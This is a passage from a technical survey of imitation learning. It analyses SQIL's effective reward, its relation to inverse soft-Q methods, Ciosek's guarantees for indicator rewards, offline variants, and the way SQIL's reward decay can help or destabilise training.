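| How often the agent visits the pair | SQIL's effective reward | Reward under the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half as often as the expert | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| As often as the expert | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three times as often | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| The expert never visits it | 0 | −0.5 |

For other weights, the two rewards differ by α instead of one half. The match holds for any data because in both cases the reward is the value that best fits two conflicting targets.

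SQIL's reward for a state-action pair falls from 1 to 0.5 as the agent comes to visit the pair as often as the expert does. In a task that never ends, this is equivalent to a fall from 0.5 to 0. An inverse method should behave this way, because once the agent matches the expert on a pair, there is no reason to push its behavior in either direction.

Suppose Q is a table, the buffers contain every state-action pair, and the averages are exact. For fixed data and a fixed policy, the gradient is then zero only when every implied reward equals its effective reward, whether or not training differentiates through the next state's soft value. With a neural network, the two kinds of update can lead to different solutions, because changing one Q-value also changes others.

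### The entropy term

The inverse objective includes H(π)/c, which SQIL's loss lacks. Minimizing this term by itself would make the policy less random, but Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that it has no effect on the Q-function's update, because the policy is fixed during that update.

Holding the policy fixed needs a justification because the policy depends on Q. A small change in Q alters the policy, which changes both the entropy and the average reward the agent collects. The Boltzmann policy maximizes reward plus entropy, so these two changes cancel to first order. Training can therefore ignore both, but it couldn't ignore only one. SQIL ignores both when it treats the agent buffer as fixed data and computes the policy from Q afterward.

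### The penalty also depends on the policy

The same argument does not cover the squared penalty on the agent's data. The policy minimizes the objective that the reward maximizes, so it benefits from making the penalty larger. For a given reward R, the exact solution is the policy that maximizes entropy plus

R + (1 − α)c R²

With α = 0.5 and c = 2, this is R + R², which increases with R from r_min to r_max, so it preserves the ranking of individual pairs by reward. But the squared term favors uneven rewards. Two steps with rewards of 0.5 and −0.3 have the same total as two steps with rewards of 0.1 each, but their modified totals are 0.54 and 0.22, respectively.

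A task with a single state shows how much this can matter. At every step, the agent chooses left or right and returns to the same state, and the expert always goes left. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left, and suppose that its buffer contains only current behavior. With λ_samp = 1, SQIL's effective reward is 1/(1 + p) for left and 0 for right. The Boltzmann policy then requires

log( p/(1 − p) ) = 1/(1 + p)

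which gives p ≈ 0.65. Regression to rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 gives the same answer. But directly minimizing χ²/2 − H(π) gives 1/(1 + p)² on the right-hand side, and p ≈ 0.60. SQIL therefore doesn't solve the chi-squared problem exactly, even in this simple case.

It's possible to say what SQIL minimizes instead. The effective reward d_E/(d_E + d_π) is the derivative of d_E log(d_E + d_π) with respect to d_π. Summed over pairs, this function is concave in the agent's occupancy measure, and so is the entropy. If SQIL settles on a policy that is best for its own effective reward, that policy must therefore maximize the sum of the two. This is the same as minimizing

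KL( d_E ‖ ½(d_E + d_π) ) − H(π)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Like the chi-squared divergence, it compares the expert with the mixture, is zero at a perfect match, and has an upper limit, in this case log 2. The result requires current data, equal buffer weights and a task that never ends. It also assumes that SQIL settles, which Garg and colleagues dispute.

To solve the original problem exactly, Al-Hafez and colleagues train an additional network to estimate future squared rewards and add its estimates to the policy's objective. This addition made little difference in their robot simulations. The gap between 0.60 and 0.65 exists in theory, but there is little evidence that it affects performance.

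### Old data in the agent buffer

In the inverse objective, E_π refers to the current policy, but SQIL's buffer also contains transitions from earlier policies. This difference has little effect in the one-state task, where p would rise only from about 0.65 to 0.66 even if the whole buffer came from random play.

The effect can be larger when earlier policies visited different states. If the agent now often visits a pair that is rare in its buffer, the effective reward for that pair stays higher than in the theory. A pair the agent has stopped visiting can keep a low reward until the old transitions leave the buffer. IQ-Learn and LS-IQ also train on stored transitions, so in this respect all three programs differ from the theory more than SQIL differs from the other two.

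### Which special-case claim holds

For a task that never ends and a temperature of one, the exact statement is as follows. With the policy and the agent's data held fixed, SQIL's loss is the same as the least-squares loss of inverse soft-Q learning with

α = 1/(1 + λ_samp) and c = (1 + λ_samp)²/(2λ_samp)

up to an overall factor, a constant added to Q, and an entropy term that is constant during the update. Both methods then use the Boltzmann policy of Q. In this sense, SQIL is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning with a squared penalty on both kinds of data.

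SQIL is not a special case of IQ-Learn as Garg and colleagues analyze it, because their theory penalizes only the expert's data. SQIL also does not exactly minimize the chi-squared divergence plus the entropy bonus, as the one-state task shows.

SQIL is also not a special case of the full LS-IQ algorithm, which replaces the target for demonstrated transitions with a fixed Q-value of r_max/(1 − γ). With c = 2 and a discount of 0.99, this value is 50, the return from a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. Al-Hafez and colleagues introduced the fixed target because demonstrations of repetitive tasks such as walking may never reach an end state that would set the scale of the Q-values. It improved performance considerably in their tests, but they acknowledge a bias toward the expert's data and justify the change only by intuition. Under the original objective, the reward for an expert state-action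 pair falls toward zero as the agent learns to match the expert, so a permanent target of 50 is too high for an agent that imitates successfully.

### What the squared penalty buys

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, explain why IQ-Learn needs regularization at all. Without entropy and without a penalty, its objective reduces to

E_E[ Q(s,a) − max_a′ Q(s,a′) ]

This function has sharp corners wherever the best action changes, which makes it hard to optimize. It also has useless solutions, since its maximum is zero and a Q-function that is zero everywhere reaches it. Entropy smooths the maximum over actions, and the squared penalty keeps the implied reward finite.

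Moulin and colleagues propose a different solution. Their algorithm updates the policy in small steps, each time against the Q-function that most favors the expert. If every policy's Q-function is linear in known features, the algorithm needs a number of expert samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of any expert's return. They see no clear way to prove a similar guarantee for IQ-Learn, which optimizes Q and derives the policy from it. SQIL does the same, so their guarantee does not apply to it.

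The penalty also reduces the effect of errors in the data. If the objective for one pair is gR − cR², where g is the difference between the expert's and the agent's frequencies, the best reward is g/(2c). An error of δ in estimating g shifts the reward by δ/(2c) and lowers the objective by only δ²/(4c). Sampling errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N with N demonstrations, so this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Doubling the demonstrations therefore halves the loss, whereas a loss proportional to δ would fall by only 29 percent.

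Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a result of this kind for a full imitation algorithm. The algorithm combines a squared penalty on expert and learner data with an entropy-like penalty on the policy. After K episodes of practice with N expert trajectories, its error is at most of order 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, even when the expert has a stochastic policy. The proof uses the curvature of the squared penalty to offset sampling errors from both sources, including those from reusing the same demonstrations in every episode. The policy penalty plays a similar role in planning.

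The result doesn't apply directly to SQIL, because the algorithm it covers adds a bonus for exploring uncertain actions and its policy maximizes the modified reward that SQIL ignores. But the proof gives a reason to penalize both kinds of data. The bound weakens as the share of expert data in the penalty approaches zero or one, and SQIL's default of equal shares avoids both extremes. Reddy and colleagues used a weight of one millionth for lunar landing, which is very close to one extreme, yet SQIL did well there, so a weak bound does not imply poor performance.

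The fast rate applies to the regularized objective, and Zhou and colleagues caution that it does not imply the same rate for matching the expert's return. The one-state task shows why, since with c = 2 the exact solution goes left only 60 percent of the time, even with unlimited data, even though the expert always goes left. Garg and colleagues also note that regularization can keep the solution from equaling the expert's policy.

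Reducing c to 0.2, which gives fixed rewards of 5 and −5, raises the figure to 94 percent for the exact solution and 99 percent for the SQIL-style regression. But when the penalty is small, reducing it further loosens Zhou and colleagues' bound roughly in proportion. A smaller penalty moves the solution closer to the expert but makes it more sensitive to errors in the data.

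## When constant rewards are enough: guarantees for deterministic experts

Even with unlimited data, the regularized methods of the previous section learn a policy that differs from the expert's. When the expert is deterministic, a simpler procedure avoids this by maximizing reward without an entropy bonus. It uses the indicator reward from random expert distillation, which is one for any demonstrated state-action pair and zero otherwise. Ciosek proved how closely the resulting policy matches the expert's.

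### The theorem

The proof covers tasks that never end and have finitely many states and actions. The agent maximizes its average reward per step, without discounting, and the occupancy measure is also an average over time. The total variation distance between two occupancy measures is the largest difference in the share of time they assign to any set of state-action pairs. At a distance of 0.1, for example, if the expert spends 5 percent of its time near the edge of the road, the agent could spend up to 15 percent of its time there.

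Every state must be reachable from every other under both the expert's policy and the agent's, and returns to a state must not be limited to multiples of a fixed period greater than one. Each policy's distribution over states then approaches a single long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. The mixing time τ_mix is the number of steps the expert's state distribution needs, from the worst possible start, to come within 1/4 of its long-run distribution in total variation distance. It therefore also measures how quickly the expert would recover from a mistake.

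Let |S| be the number of states, η the distance we are willing to accept and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Suppose the demonstrations are a single trajectory of N transitions, with

N ≥ max{ 800|S|, 450 log(2/δ) } · τ_mix³ / η²

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an agent that maximizes the average indicator reward has an occupancy measure within η of the expert's. For any true reward between zero and one, it also earns at most η less per step than the expert.

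### Why a high indicator reward implies imitation

The proof begins with the reward that the expert itself would earn. The expert loses reward only in states that the demonstrations happen to miss. Standard results on Markov chains show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the frequencies in the demonstrations are within a distance κ of the expert's long-run frequencies, where

κ = √( 4.5 τ_mix log(2/δ) / N ) + √( 8|S| τ_mix / N )

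The missing pairs have zero frequency in the demonstrations, so the expert spends at most a fraction κ of its time on them and earns at least 1 − κ per step. An agent that maximizes the same reward earns at least as much.

A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so the agent earns a reward of one only when it takes the action the expert would take. The agent therefore agrees with the expert on at least a fraction 1 − κ of the steps in its own trajectories. BC has no such guarantee outside the states the expert visits.

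Suppose a machine has a one in a thousand chance of jamming at each step, and the expert always clears a jam at once with a reset button. The chance that 500 demonstrated steps contain no jam is 61 percent. In that case, a cloned policy has no data on jams and may press the wrong button forever. An agent that maximizes the indicator reward receives no reward while the machine is jammed, so it learns to press reset.

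The last step of the proof turns agreement into similar long-run behavior. If the agent acts as the expert would for a long stretch, its distribution over states approaches the expert's. The distance at least halves every τ_mix steps, so the sum of the distances over the whole stretch stays below 2τ_mix, however long the stretch lasts. Each stretch of agreement therefore costs a bounded amount of reward compared with the expert's average, at most 4τ_mix by Ciosek's accounting. Disagreements on a share κ of the steps divide the agent's behavior into about κ stretches per step, so the total loss per step is at most

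κ · (1 + 4τ_mix)

The sample bound makes this smaller than η. The result holds for every reward between zero and one, including rewards that equal one on a chosen set of pairs and zero elsewhere, so it also bounds the total variation distance.

One step of the published proof needs a repair. It treats stretches of a given length as typical samples of expert behavior, but a stretch ends when the agent meets an unfamiliar state, so its length depends on the states in it. A telescoping argument gives the same bound without this problem. Let μ be the expert's average reward, and let h(s) be the total reward above μ that the expert collects over time when it starts in state s. Whenever a is the expert's action,

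h(s) = R(s,a) − μ + E[h(s′)]

The h(s) and E[h(s′)] terms cancel in the agent's long-run average, so only steps on which the agent disagrees with the expert can lower its average reward. Each such step accounts for a loss of at most μ plus the range of h, and that range is at most 4τ_mix.

### How loose the sample bound is

For 100 states, a mixing time of 5, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first entry in the maximum is 80,000 and the second is about 1,660. Multiplying 80,000 by 125 and by 100 gives one billion demonstrated transitions, which is far too many for such a small problem.

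Most of the excess comes from the first step of the proof, which requires enough demonstrations to estimate the frequency of every state accurately. A bound on the share of time the expert spends in states missing from the demonstrations would suffice. With N independent samples, this share is on average at most |S|/(2.72N). The example requires κ to be at most 0.1/21, or about 0.0048, which roughly 7,700 independent samples would achieve on average. Successive steps of a trajectory are correlated, which raises this number roughly in proportion to the mixing time, not by a factor of 100,000.

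A user therefore can't use the bound to decide how many demonstrations to collect. The bound also does not show that the indicator reward needs fewer demonstrations than BC. For deterministic experts, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that the expected loss of BC shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrated episodes. In Ciosek's bound, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, though the comparison is rough because the settings differ.

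The theorem does show that, with enough demonstrations, one run of reinforcement learning suffices, without a discriminator. It assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the indicator reward, but it doesn't limit how much practice this takes. Finding that policy can be very difficult when the reward is sparse, and SQIL makes it easier by replaying the demonstrations.

Ciosek warns that the bound can be very loose when the expert mixes slowly, and advises against using the method in safety-critical settings without checking the assumptions.

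### The continuous-control experiments

The indicator reward does not suit continuous actions, so for his experiments Ciosek replaced it with one minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated state-action pair. An agent at distance 0.1 from that pair earns 0.99. The theorem does not cover this reward, because maximizing it is a different problem from maximizing the indicator.

He compared the method with BC, SQIL, GAIL and GMMIL (an adversarial method that uses a different distance) on four simulated robots (Hopper, Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah). All methods except BC used the same soft actor-critic implementation, with 500,000 steps of practice and five seeds. With 16 demonstrated episodes, every method except BC worked well. With fewer episodes, the nearest-pair reward was competitive on all four robots, and on Ant it reached top performance with less data than the other methods.

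The comparison gives little reason to prefer the nearest-pair reward to SQIL on performance, and the two took about the same time on Hopper:

| Method | Running time on Hopper |
|---|---|
| BC | 17 seconds |
| SQIL | 95 minutes |
| Nearest-pair reward | 99 minutes |
| GAIL | 214 minutes |
| GMMIL | 449 minutes |

The shared implementation omitted the entropy term from the actor update because Ciosek found that it made no difference. His version of SQIL is therefore more a test of the rewards of one and zero than of the soft part of the algorithm.

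A fixed reward does have the practical advantage of making progress easier to track without access to the true reward. On Hopper, the agent's total nearest-pair reward rose almost in a straight line with its true score during the first 50,000 steps of training. Tracking progress is harder with SQIL or GAIL because the reward for the same behavior changes during training.

### Why the theorem does not cover SQIL

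The proof compares the agent's reward with the expert's under the same fixed reward function. SQIL has no such fixed function, because the effective reward of a demonstrated pair falls as the agent learns to produce it. Ciosek makes this point when contrasting the two methods.

SQIL also maximizes entropy, unlike a deterministic expert. In the previous section's one-state task, the expert always goes left, but an agent with the indicator reward and a temperature of one goes left only 73 percent of the time.

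The entropy bonus alone would not invalidate the guarantee, because a small extension of the proof covers it. Suppose the agent maximizes its reward plus T times its entropy, where T is the temperature. The expert has no entropy and earns at least 1 − κ. With |A| actions, the agent's entropy is at most log |A| per step, so it can give up at most T log |A| of reward in exchange. It therefore disagrees with the expert on at most a share κ + T log |A| of its steps. In the numerical example, with two actions, entropy adds less than 0.05 to the final distance if the temperature is below about 0.0034, which is equivalent to a reward of about 290 at a temperature of one. This is also a worst case, and in the one-state task a reward of 5.3 is enough for the agent to go left 99.5 percent of the time.

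### Why no fixed reward can reproduce a stochastic expert

The theorem cannot do without a deterministic expert. Consider the junction where the expert turns left nine times in ten, and let the two turns have any fixed rewards, r_left and r_right. An agent that turns left with probability p earns on average

p · r_left + (1 − p) · r_right

This is a straight line in p. If the rewards differ, the best policy always takes the same turn, and if they are equal, every p is equally good, so no pair of rewards makes 0.9 the only best choice. The indicator reward treats both turns equally because both appear in the demonstrations. An agent that always turns right therefore earns the full reward, although its total variation distance from the expert is 0.9.

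The same holds in larger tasks. Average reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. So whenever a stochastic expert is optimal for some fixed reward, a deterministic policy is optimal too, and reinforcement learning may well find it instead.

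Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) treat this as part of a wider problem in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Many goals, including imitation, amount to minimizing a convex function of the occupancy measure, and they show that no fixed reward can express such goals in general. At the junction, (p − 0.9)² is such a function. To minimize it by reinforcement learning, the reward for turning left must be higher than the reward for turning right while p is below 0.9, and lower once p is above it. Zahavy and colleagues therefore let the reward change during training, as it does in GAIL and as the effective reward does in SQIL.

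The impossibility applies to ordinary reinforcement learning. With an entropy bonus at a temperature of one, a fixed reward that is log 9 higher for turning left than for turning right makes the agent turn left exactly 90 percent of the time. But setting that reward requires an estimate of the expert's probabilities, which Watson and colleagues get from a cloned policy. If both turns instead have a reward of one, the agent turns left half the time.

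Reproducing the expert's probabilities may not matter if the aim is to do as well as the expert. An expert who is optimal for the true reward randomizes only among equally good actions. Each of those actions then satisfies the equation for h(s) above, so an agent that sticks to demonstrated actions loses nothing by choosing them with different probabilities. The true-reward part of Ciosek's guarantee therefore extends to such experts, provided the demonstrations include nearly all of the actions they use. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, assigning the maximum value to every action an optimal expert might take.

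The indicator reward fails when the expert sometimes makes random mistakes. Suppose there are ten actions, and on 10 percent of steps the expert picks one at random. Any given wrong action makes up 1 percent of the expert's choices in a state. There is a 63 percent chance that the demonstrations contain that action after 100 visits to the state, and a 99 percent chance after 500. Once the demonstrations contain it, it earns the same reward as the right action, so more demonstrations make the reward less informative.

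### Learning from demonstrations alone

Ciosek's agent can practice in its environment without limit. In some applications, an agent must instead learn offline from stored data, for example because a mistake would be dangerous.

Garg and colleagues tried SQIL offline on small control tasks and found it uncompetitive, but published no scores for it. Their own method, IQ-Learn, matched the expert on one of the tasks, Acrobot, with a single demonstration.

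SQIL has difficulty without agent data because every transition then has a reward of one, so nothing in the loss distinguishes the expert's action from the others. In a never-ending task with two actions and a discount of 0.99, setting every Q-value to about 169 reduces the loss to zero, but the resulting agent acts completely at random. IQ-Learn avoids this because its offline objective keeps the BC loss.

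Training doesn't have to end at the random solution. In the Lunar Lander ablation, SQIL without agent samples still landed 87 percent of the time from the usual start. If the network's Q-values start near zero, training raises those of the demonstrated actions, and the others may stay lower. Whether they do depends on how the network generalizes and when training stops.

### Adding exploratory data

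Stored transitions from other policies can partly replace interaction with the environment. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (Smith, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) extends Ciosek's theorem to this case. The method combines the demonstrations with a larger exploratory dataset, gives every transition the indicator reward and runs an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm. An exploratory transition that matches a demonstrated pair gets a reward of one, whereas SQIL would give it zero.

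Their theorem requires the same number of demonstrations as Ciosek's, up to a constant factor, so the additional data needed to learn offline are mostly exploratory. The policy that collected these data must visit every state-action pair with at least a minimum frequency, and the required number of transitions grows as 1/η⁸, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the acceptable error therefore multiplies the requirement by about 256. This is an upper bound for an algorithm that Smith and colleagues call somewhat impractical, so the true requirement may be far lower.

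For their experiments, they used a reward based on distance to the nearest demonstrated pair and a standard offline algorithm that also keeps the agent close to the stored actions. The exploratory data came from a mediocre policy, and the scores are normalized so that 100 represents a reference expert:

| Task | Exploratory policy | BC on demonstrations | Smith and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
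| Hopper | 55.6 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 111.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 42.7 | 4.9 | 49.9 | 94.4 |
| Walker2d | 67.4 | 27.0 | 80.7 | 107.7 |
| Ant | 88.3 | 21.7 | 104.9 | 121.6 |

Across the four tasks combined, their method was the only one tested that beat the exploratory policy by a statistically significant margin. It closed between 14 and 50 percent of the gap between that policy and the expert, so the quality of the exploratory data accounts for much of the score. The demonstrations also came from a stochastic policy, so the theorem does not apply to these experiments.

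*SEABO* (2024) also rewards transitions for being close to their nearest neighbor in the demonstrations. On a range of offline tasks with a single demonstration, it was competitive with algorithms that had the true rewards.

### Zero rewards for unlabeled data

In a related offline problem, a small dataset has true rewards and a large one has none. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the unlabeled transitions the lowest possible reward, zero. Unlike SQIL, this method uses true rewards for the labeled data, but it makes the same kind of error as SQIL when it gives zero reward to good behavior in the unlabeled data.

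In the proven bound, the wrong reward labels add a bias, while the extra data reduce sampling error. The bias grows linearly with the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the sampling error grows quadratically. Labeling the unlabeled data with zero reward should therefore help most in long tasks with plenty of such data.

Their results on Hopper separate the effect of the wrong labels from that of the extra data. Each row uses 10,000 labeled transitions and about a million unlabeled ones:

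| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | With zero rewards | With true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

In the second row, the extra data hurt, but true rewards would not have helped, so the wrong labels were not the cause. In the last row, they clearly were. Most surprisingly, the score in the third row rose by 31 points even though nearly a million expert transitions had a reward of zero. Yu and colleagues explain that if the labeled data are a uniform sample of the whole, zero labels shrink the reward of every state-action pair by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same.

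The gains were larger in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. In a medium maze, an agent trained on 10,000 expert transitions alone scored 17.2. Adding unlabeled data with zero rewards raised the score to 82.7, almost the 83.1 reached with true rewards. Labeling that data with a reward model trained on the labeled data instead gave a score of zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that such models overrate some unlabeled behavior and the agent exploits the error, whereas a label of zero cannot be too high.

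These results support constant rewards only under fairly narrow conditions. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) says the zero-label method suits "highly specific" scenarios. A good score is also weak evidence that the reward is correct, since *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that offline algorithms can learn the right behavior from wrong rewards.

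### When interaction helps

An agent can interact with the environment on its own, as in SQIL, or also ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, as in DAgger. The theoretical results differ for these two kinds of interaction.

When the number of states is finite, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that querying the expert does not improve the worst-case expected loss, which is of order |S|H²/N after N expert episodes of length H. Knowing the transition probabilities reduces the loss for a deterministic expert to order |S|H^(3/2)/N or less, a tenfold improvement at 100 steps. An agent with unlimited practice could learn these probabilities, so practice alone can offer roughly this improvement. Ciosek's bound is too loose to show whether the indicator reward achieves it.

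For larger problems, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many candidate policies or rewards the learner must choose among. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) analyze an agent that practices without seeing rewards. For stochastic experts, the number of demonstrations that BC needs grows with the log of the number of candidate policies, while the number their method needs depends on the log of the number of candidate rewards. In a maze with 100 cells and four moves in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, with a log of about 139. If the reward depends only on which cell is the goal, there are 100 candidate rewards, with a log of about 4.6. Practice can therefore replace many demonstrations when there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies.

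Li and colleagues prove that with stochastic experts, the number of demonstrations needed to reach an error of ε must grow in proportion to 1/ε², however much the agent practices. With a deterministic expert, BC needs a number proportional to only 1/ε, so it can catch up with methods that use practice when the required accuracy is high.

Asking the expert becomes valuable when the demonstrations contain mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is replaced by noise with a fixed probability, while the learner tries to match the expert without the noise. The number of recorded demonstrations needed then grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. At a noise rate of 10 percent and 100 steps, the paper's bound is about 46,000 times the bound without noise. If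 the learner can query the noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the growth is only polynomial.

Queries also help when the agent's network cannot represent the expert's policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits* rules out an advantage from queries only for learners that can represent any policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of simulated control tasks from 50 to 450 steps and found that BC's errors grew strongly with length, while DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments in which the network could represent the expert had found little dependence on length, so the paper suggests that this limitation of the network matters more than a shortage of data. According to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent errors from compounding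 exponentially in continuous control.

Viano and colleagues identify a further risk for offline methods that derive their policy from a Q-function, as IQ-Learn and SQIL do. In their example with three states and two steps, two actions have the same value under the expert's Q-function, but the expert takes only one of them. A policy computed from that Q-function takes both equally often, so it regularly enters a state that the demonstrations never cover. The learner has no data showing which action is right there, and in at least one version of the task it earns at least 0.25 less reward than the expert, even with infinite data. The result assumes that the learner can choose between only two Q-functions, whereas a neural network can represent far more. In this example, a single query to the expert in the missing state solves the problem.

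## What happens when the agent's own expert-like behavior earns zero

Unlike the indicator reward, SQIL's effective reward falls as the agent learns to imitate the expert. The Q-value of the expert's action then moves closer to those of other actions, so the Boltzmann policy becomes more random. Later papers attribute sharp drops in SQIL's performance to this feedback loop.

The loop also works in the other direction, because a more random agent collects fewer expert-like transitions, and the effective reward recovers once the older ones have left the buffer. The decay therefore tends to limit itself, at least when the Q-function fits the data exactly and the buffer's data reflects the current policy.

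### Where the loop settles

The two-state example left the agent's own stays in A out of its buffer. Now let the buffer hold the agent's long-run behavior, with λ_samp = 1. Under the policy calculated earlier, stays in A make up 68 percent of all the agent's steps, so the effective reward for staying in A drops from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.68), or 0.59. Solving the soft Bellman equations with this reward gives a new policy, whose behavior fills a new buffer and changes the reward again:

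| Round | Effective reward for staying in A | Probability of staying in A | Probability of returning from B | Stays in A as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Settled | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The reward overshoots, recovers and settles at about 0.66. At this self-consistent point, the policy is optimal for the reward plus the entropy bonus, and the policy's own buffer produces that reward. The agent imitates less well than it did under a constant reward of one, but it doesn't unlearn the task.

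The loss is also easy to undo in this example. Raising the expert's reward from 1 to 1.68 would make the effective reward at the original policy 1.68/1.68 = 1, and the agent would again stay in A 84 percent of the time. With a single demonstrated pair, the decay has the same effect as a smaller reward. When the demonstrations contain several pairs, their effective rewards fall by different amounts, which can be useful.

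### How the decay can help

In a problem with one state and two actions, an expert might go left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent. Both actions appear in the demonstrations, so both have an indicator reward of one, and soft Q-learning chooses each action half the time at any temperature.

Under SQIL, an agent that goes left half the time has an effective reward of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 0.58, for going left and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.38, for going right. This pushes it toward the left. As it goes left more often, the reward for left falls and the reward for right rises, until both equal 0.5 at exactly 70/30. The entropy bonus pulls the other way, toward 50/50. If p is the probability of going left and T is the temperature, the two forces balance where

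T · log( p/(1 − p) ) = 0.7/(0.7 + p) − 0.3/(1.3 − p)

| Temperature | Indicator reward | SQIL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | 54/46 |
| 0.1 | 50/50 | 65/35 |
| 0.01 | 50/50 | 69/31 |

As the temperature falls, SQIL's solution approaches the expert's 70/30 split. No fixed reward can make an agent without an entropy bonus prefer this split, but SQIL reaches it without estimating the expert's probabilities. SQIL would also reproduce an expert's occasional mistakes at roughly the rate the expert makes them.

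This benefit comes from the decay, so it disappears if the decay is suppressed. With λ_samp = 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, the solution is only 52/48.

The calculation assumes that the demonstrations show the expert's true proportions, which requires many visits to the same state. In continuous tasks, a demonstrated state typically appears only once, with one action, so the network can estimate the proportions only by pooling similar states. The calculation also assumes that the agent buffer contains only current behavior. If half of the buffer came from earlier play at 50/50, the rewards would be equal when the whole buffer was at 70/30, and at a low temperature the agent would approach 90/10 to offset the older data.

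### Overshooting the solution

Training may never reach a self-consistent point, even when one exists. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the agent starts with a 0.50 probability of going left. It solves for the best policy, replaces its whole buffer with that policy's behavior, and repeats. The probability of going left becomes 0.89, then 0.05, 0.999 and 0.003, and it keeps alternating between values near 0 and 1 instead of settling at the self-consistent value of 0.65. At a temperature of one, the same procedure converges within a few rounds.

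The swings occur because each effective reward describes the policy that filled the buffer, and the new policy moves too far in response. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) describes the same weakness in methods with a discriminator, where the learned reward is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid if the policy changes too greedily. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) notes that without entropy, a policy that always responds optimally to the latest reward typically shifts rapidly and doesn't converge.

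SQIL has some protection against this because it takes small gradient steps instead of solving for a new policy each time, and because its buffer changes gradually. In the example, if each new policy replaced a fixed share of the buffer, chosen at random, the process would settle near the solution as long as that share was below about 57 percent at a temperature of 0.1, or about 8 percent at 0.01. Old data bias the effective reward, but they also damp the swings. Lower temperatures bring the solution closer to 70/30 but make training more likely to overshoot.

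Arenz and Neumann deal with overshooting by adding a penalty, which SQIL lacks, for moving away from the previous policy. In the one-state task, leaving out the entropy bonus, the reward for an action is the log of the expert's frequency divided by the old policy's frequency. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new policy to the old one. Subtracting it from the expected reward cancels the old policy's frequencies, so the agent only has to minimize the divergence from its new policy to the expert. An agent starting at 50/50 therefore reaches 70/30 in one step, whereas without the penalty it would always go left. Arenz and Neumann prove more generally that their method improves the policy even with large updates, provided the discriminator is optimal.

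### Whether SQIL has a point to converge to

Garg and colleagues make a stronger objection. The same state-action pair can have a reward of one or zero, so they argue that SQIL's target shifts randomly with the sampling, that no unique convergence point exists, and that training can become numerically unstable near the end.

This is too strong as a claim about the average update. On average, training moves toward the effective reward, which is a fixed function of how often the expert and the agent visit the pair. The one-state task also has a unique solution, because the left side of the balance equation rises with p and the right side falls. For larger tasks that never end, the solution is unique when the agent's data are current and the buffers have equal weight, because SQIL then minimizes a divergence whose corresponding objective is concave in the agent's occupancy measure.

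The objection is correct that the labels add noise. If the effective reward is r, the labels have variance r(1 − r). This variance is highest, at 0.25, when r = 0.5, which is when the agent visits a pair exactly as often as the expert and so imitates it best.

How much this matters depends on the temperature. If each update moves a Q-value one thousandth of the way toward its latest label, the Q-value fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.011, even without errors in the next state's value. At a temperature of one, this changes the policy by a fraction of a percentage point. At 0.01, the correct Q-values for left and right differ by only 0.008, and an error of one standard deviation in either moves the probability of going left from 69 percent to 42 or 87 percent. A learning rate that shrinks over time would average the noise away, but deep reinforcement learning usually keeps the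 rate roughly constant.

Garg and colleagues compared IQ-Learn with SQIL on Atari games, using Reddy and colleagues' public code and 20 demonstrations. They report that IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods such as SQIL, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On Breakout, for example, IQ-Learn reached 320 points and the expert 376. These results are evidence that SQIL performs worse in general, but they don't show that random labels caused its lower scores.

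### Reports of collapse

Evidence of collapse appeared within about a year of SQIL's release. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020) compared SQIL with GAIL, AIRL (a variant of GAIL), and its own method, ASAF. ASAF keeps a discriminator but builds the policy into it, so training the discriminator also trains the policy, without a separate reinforcement-learning step.

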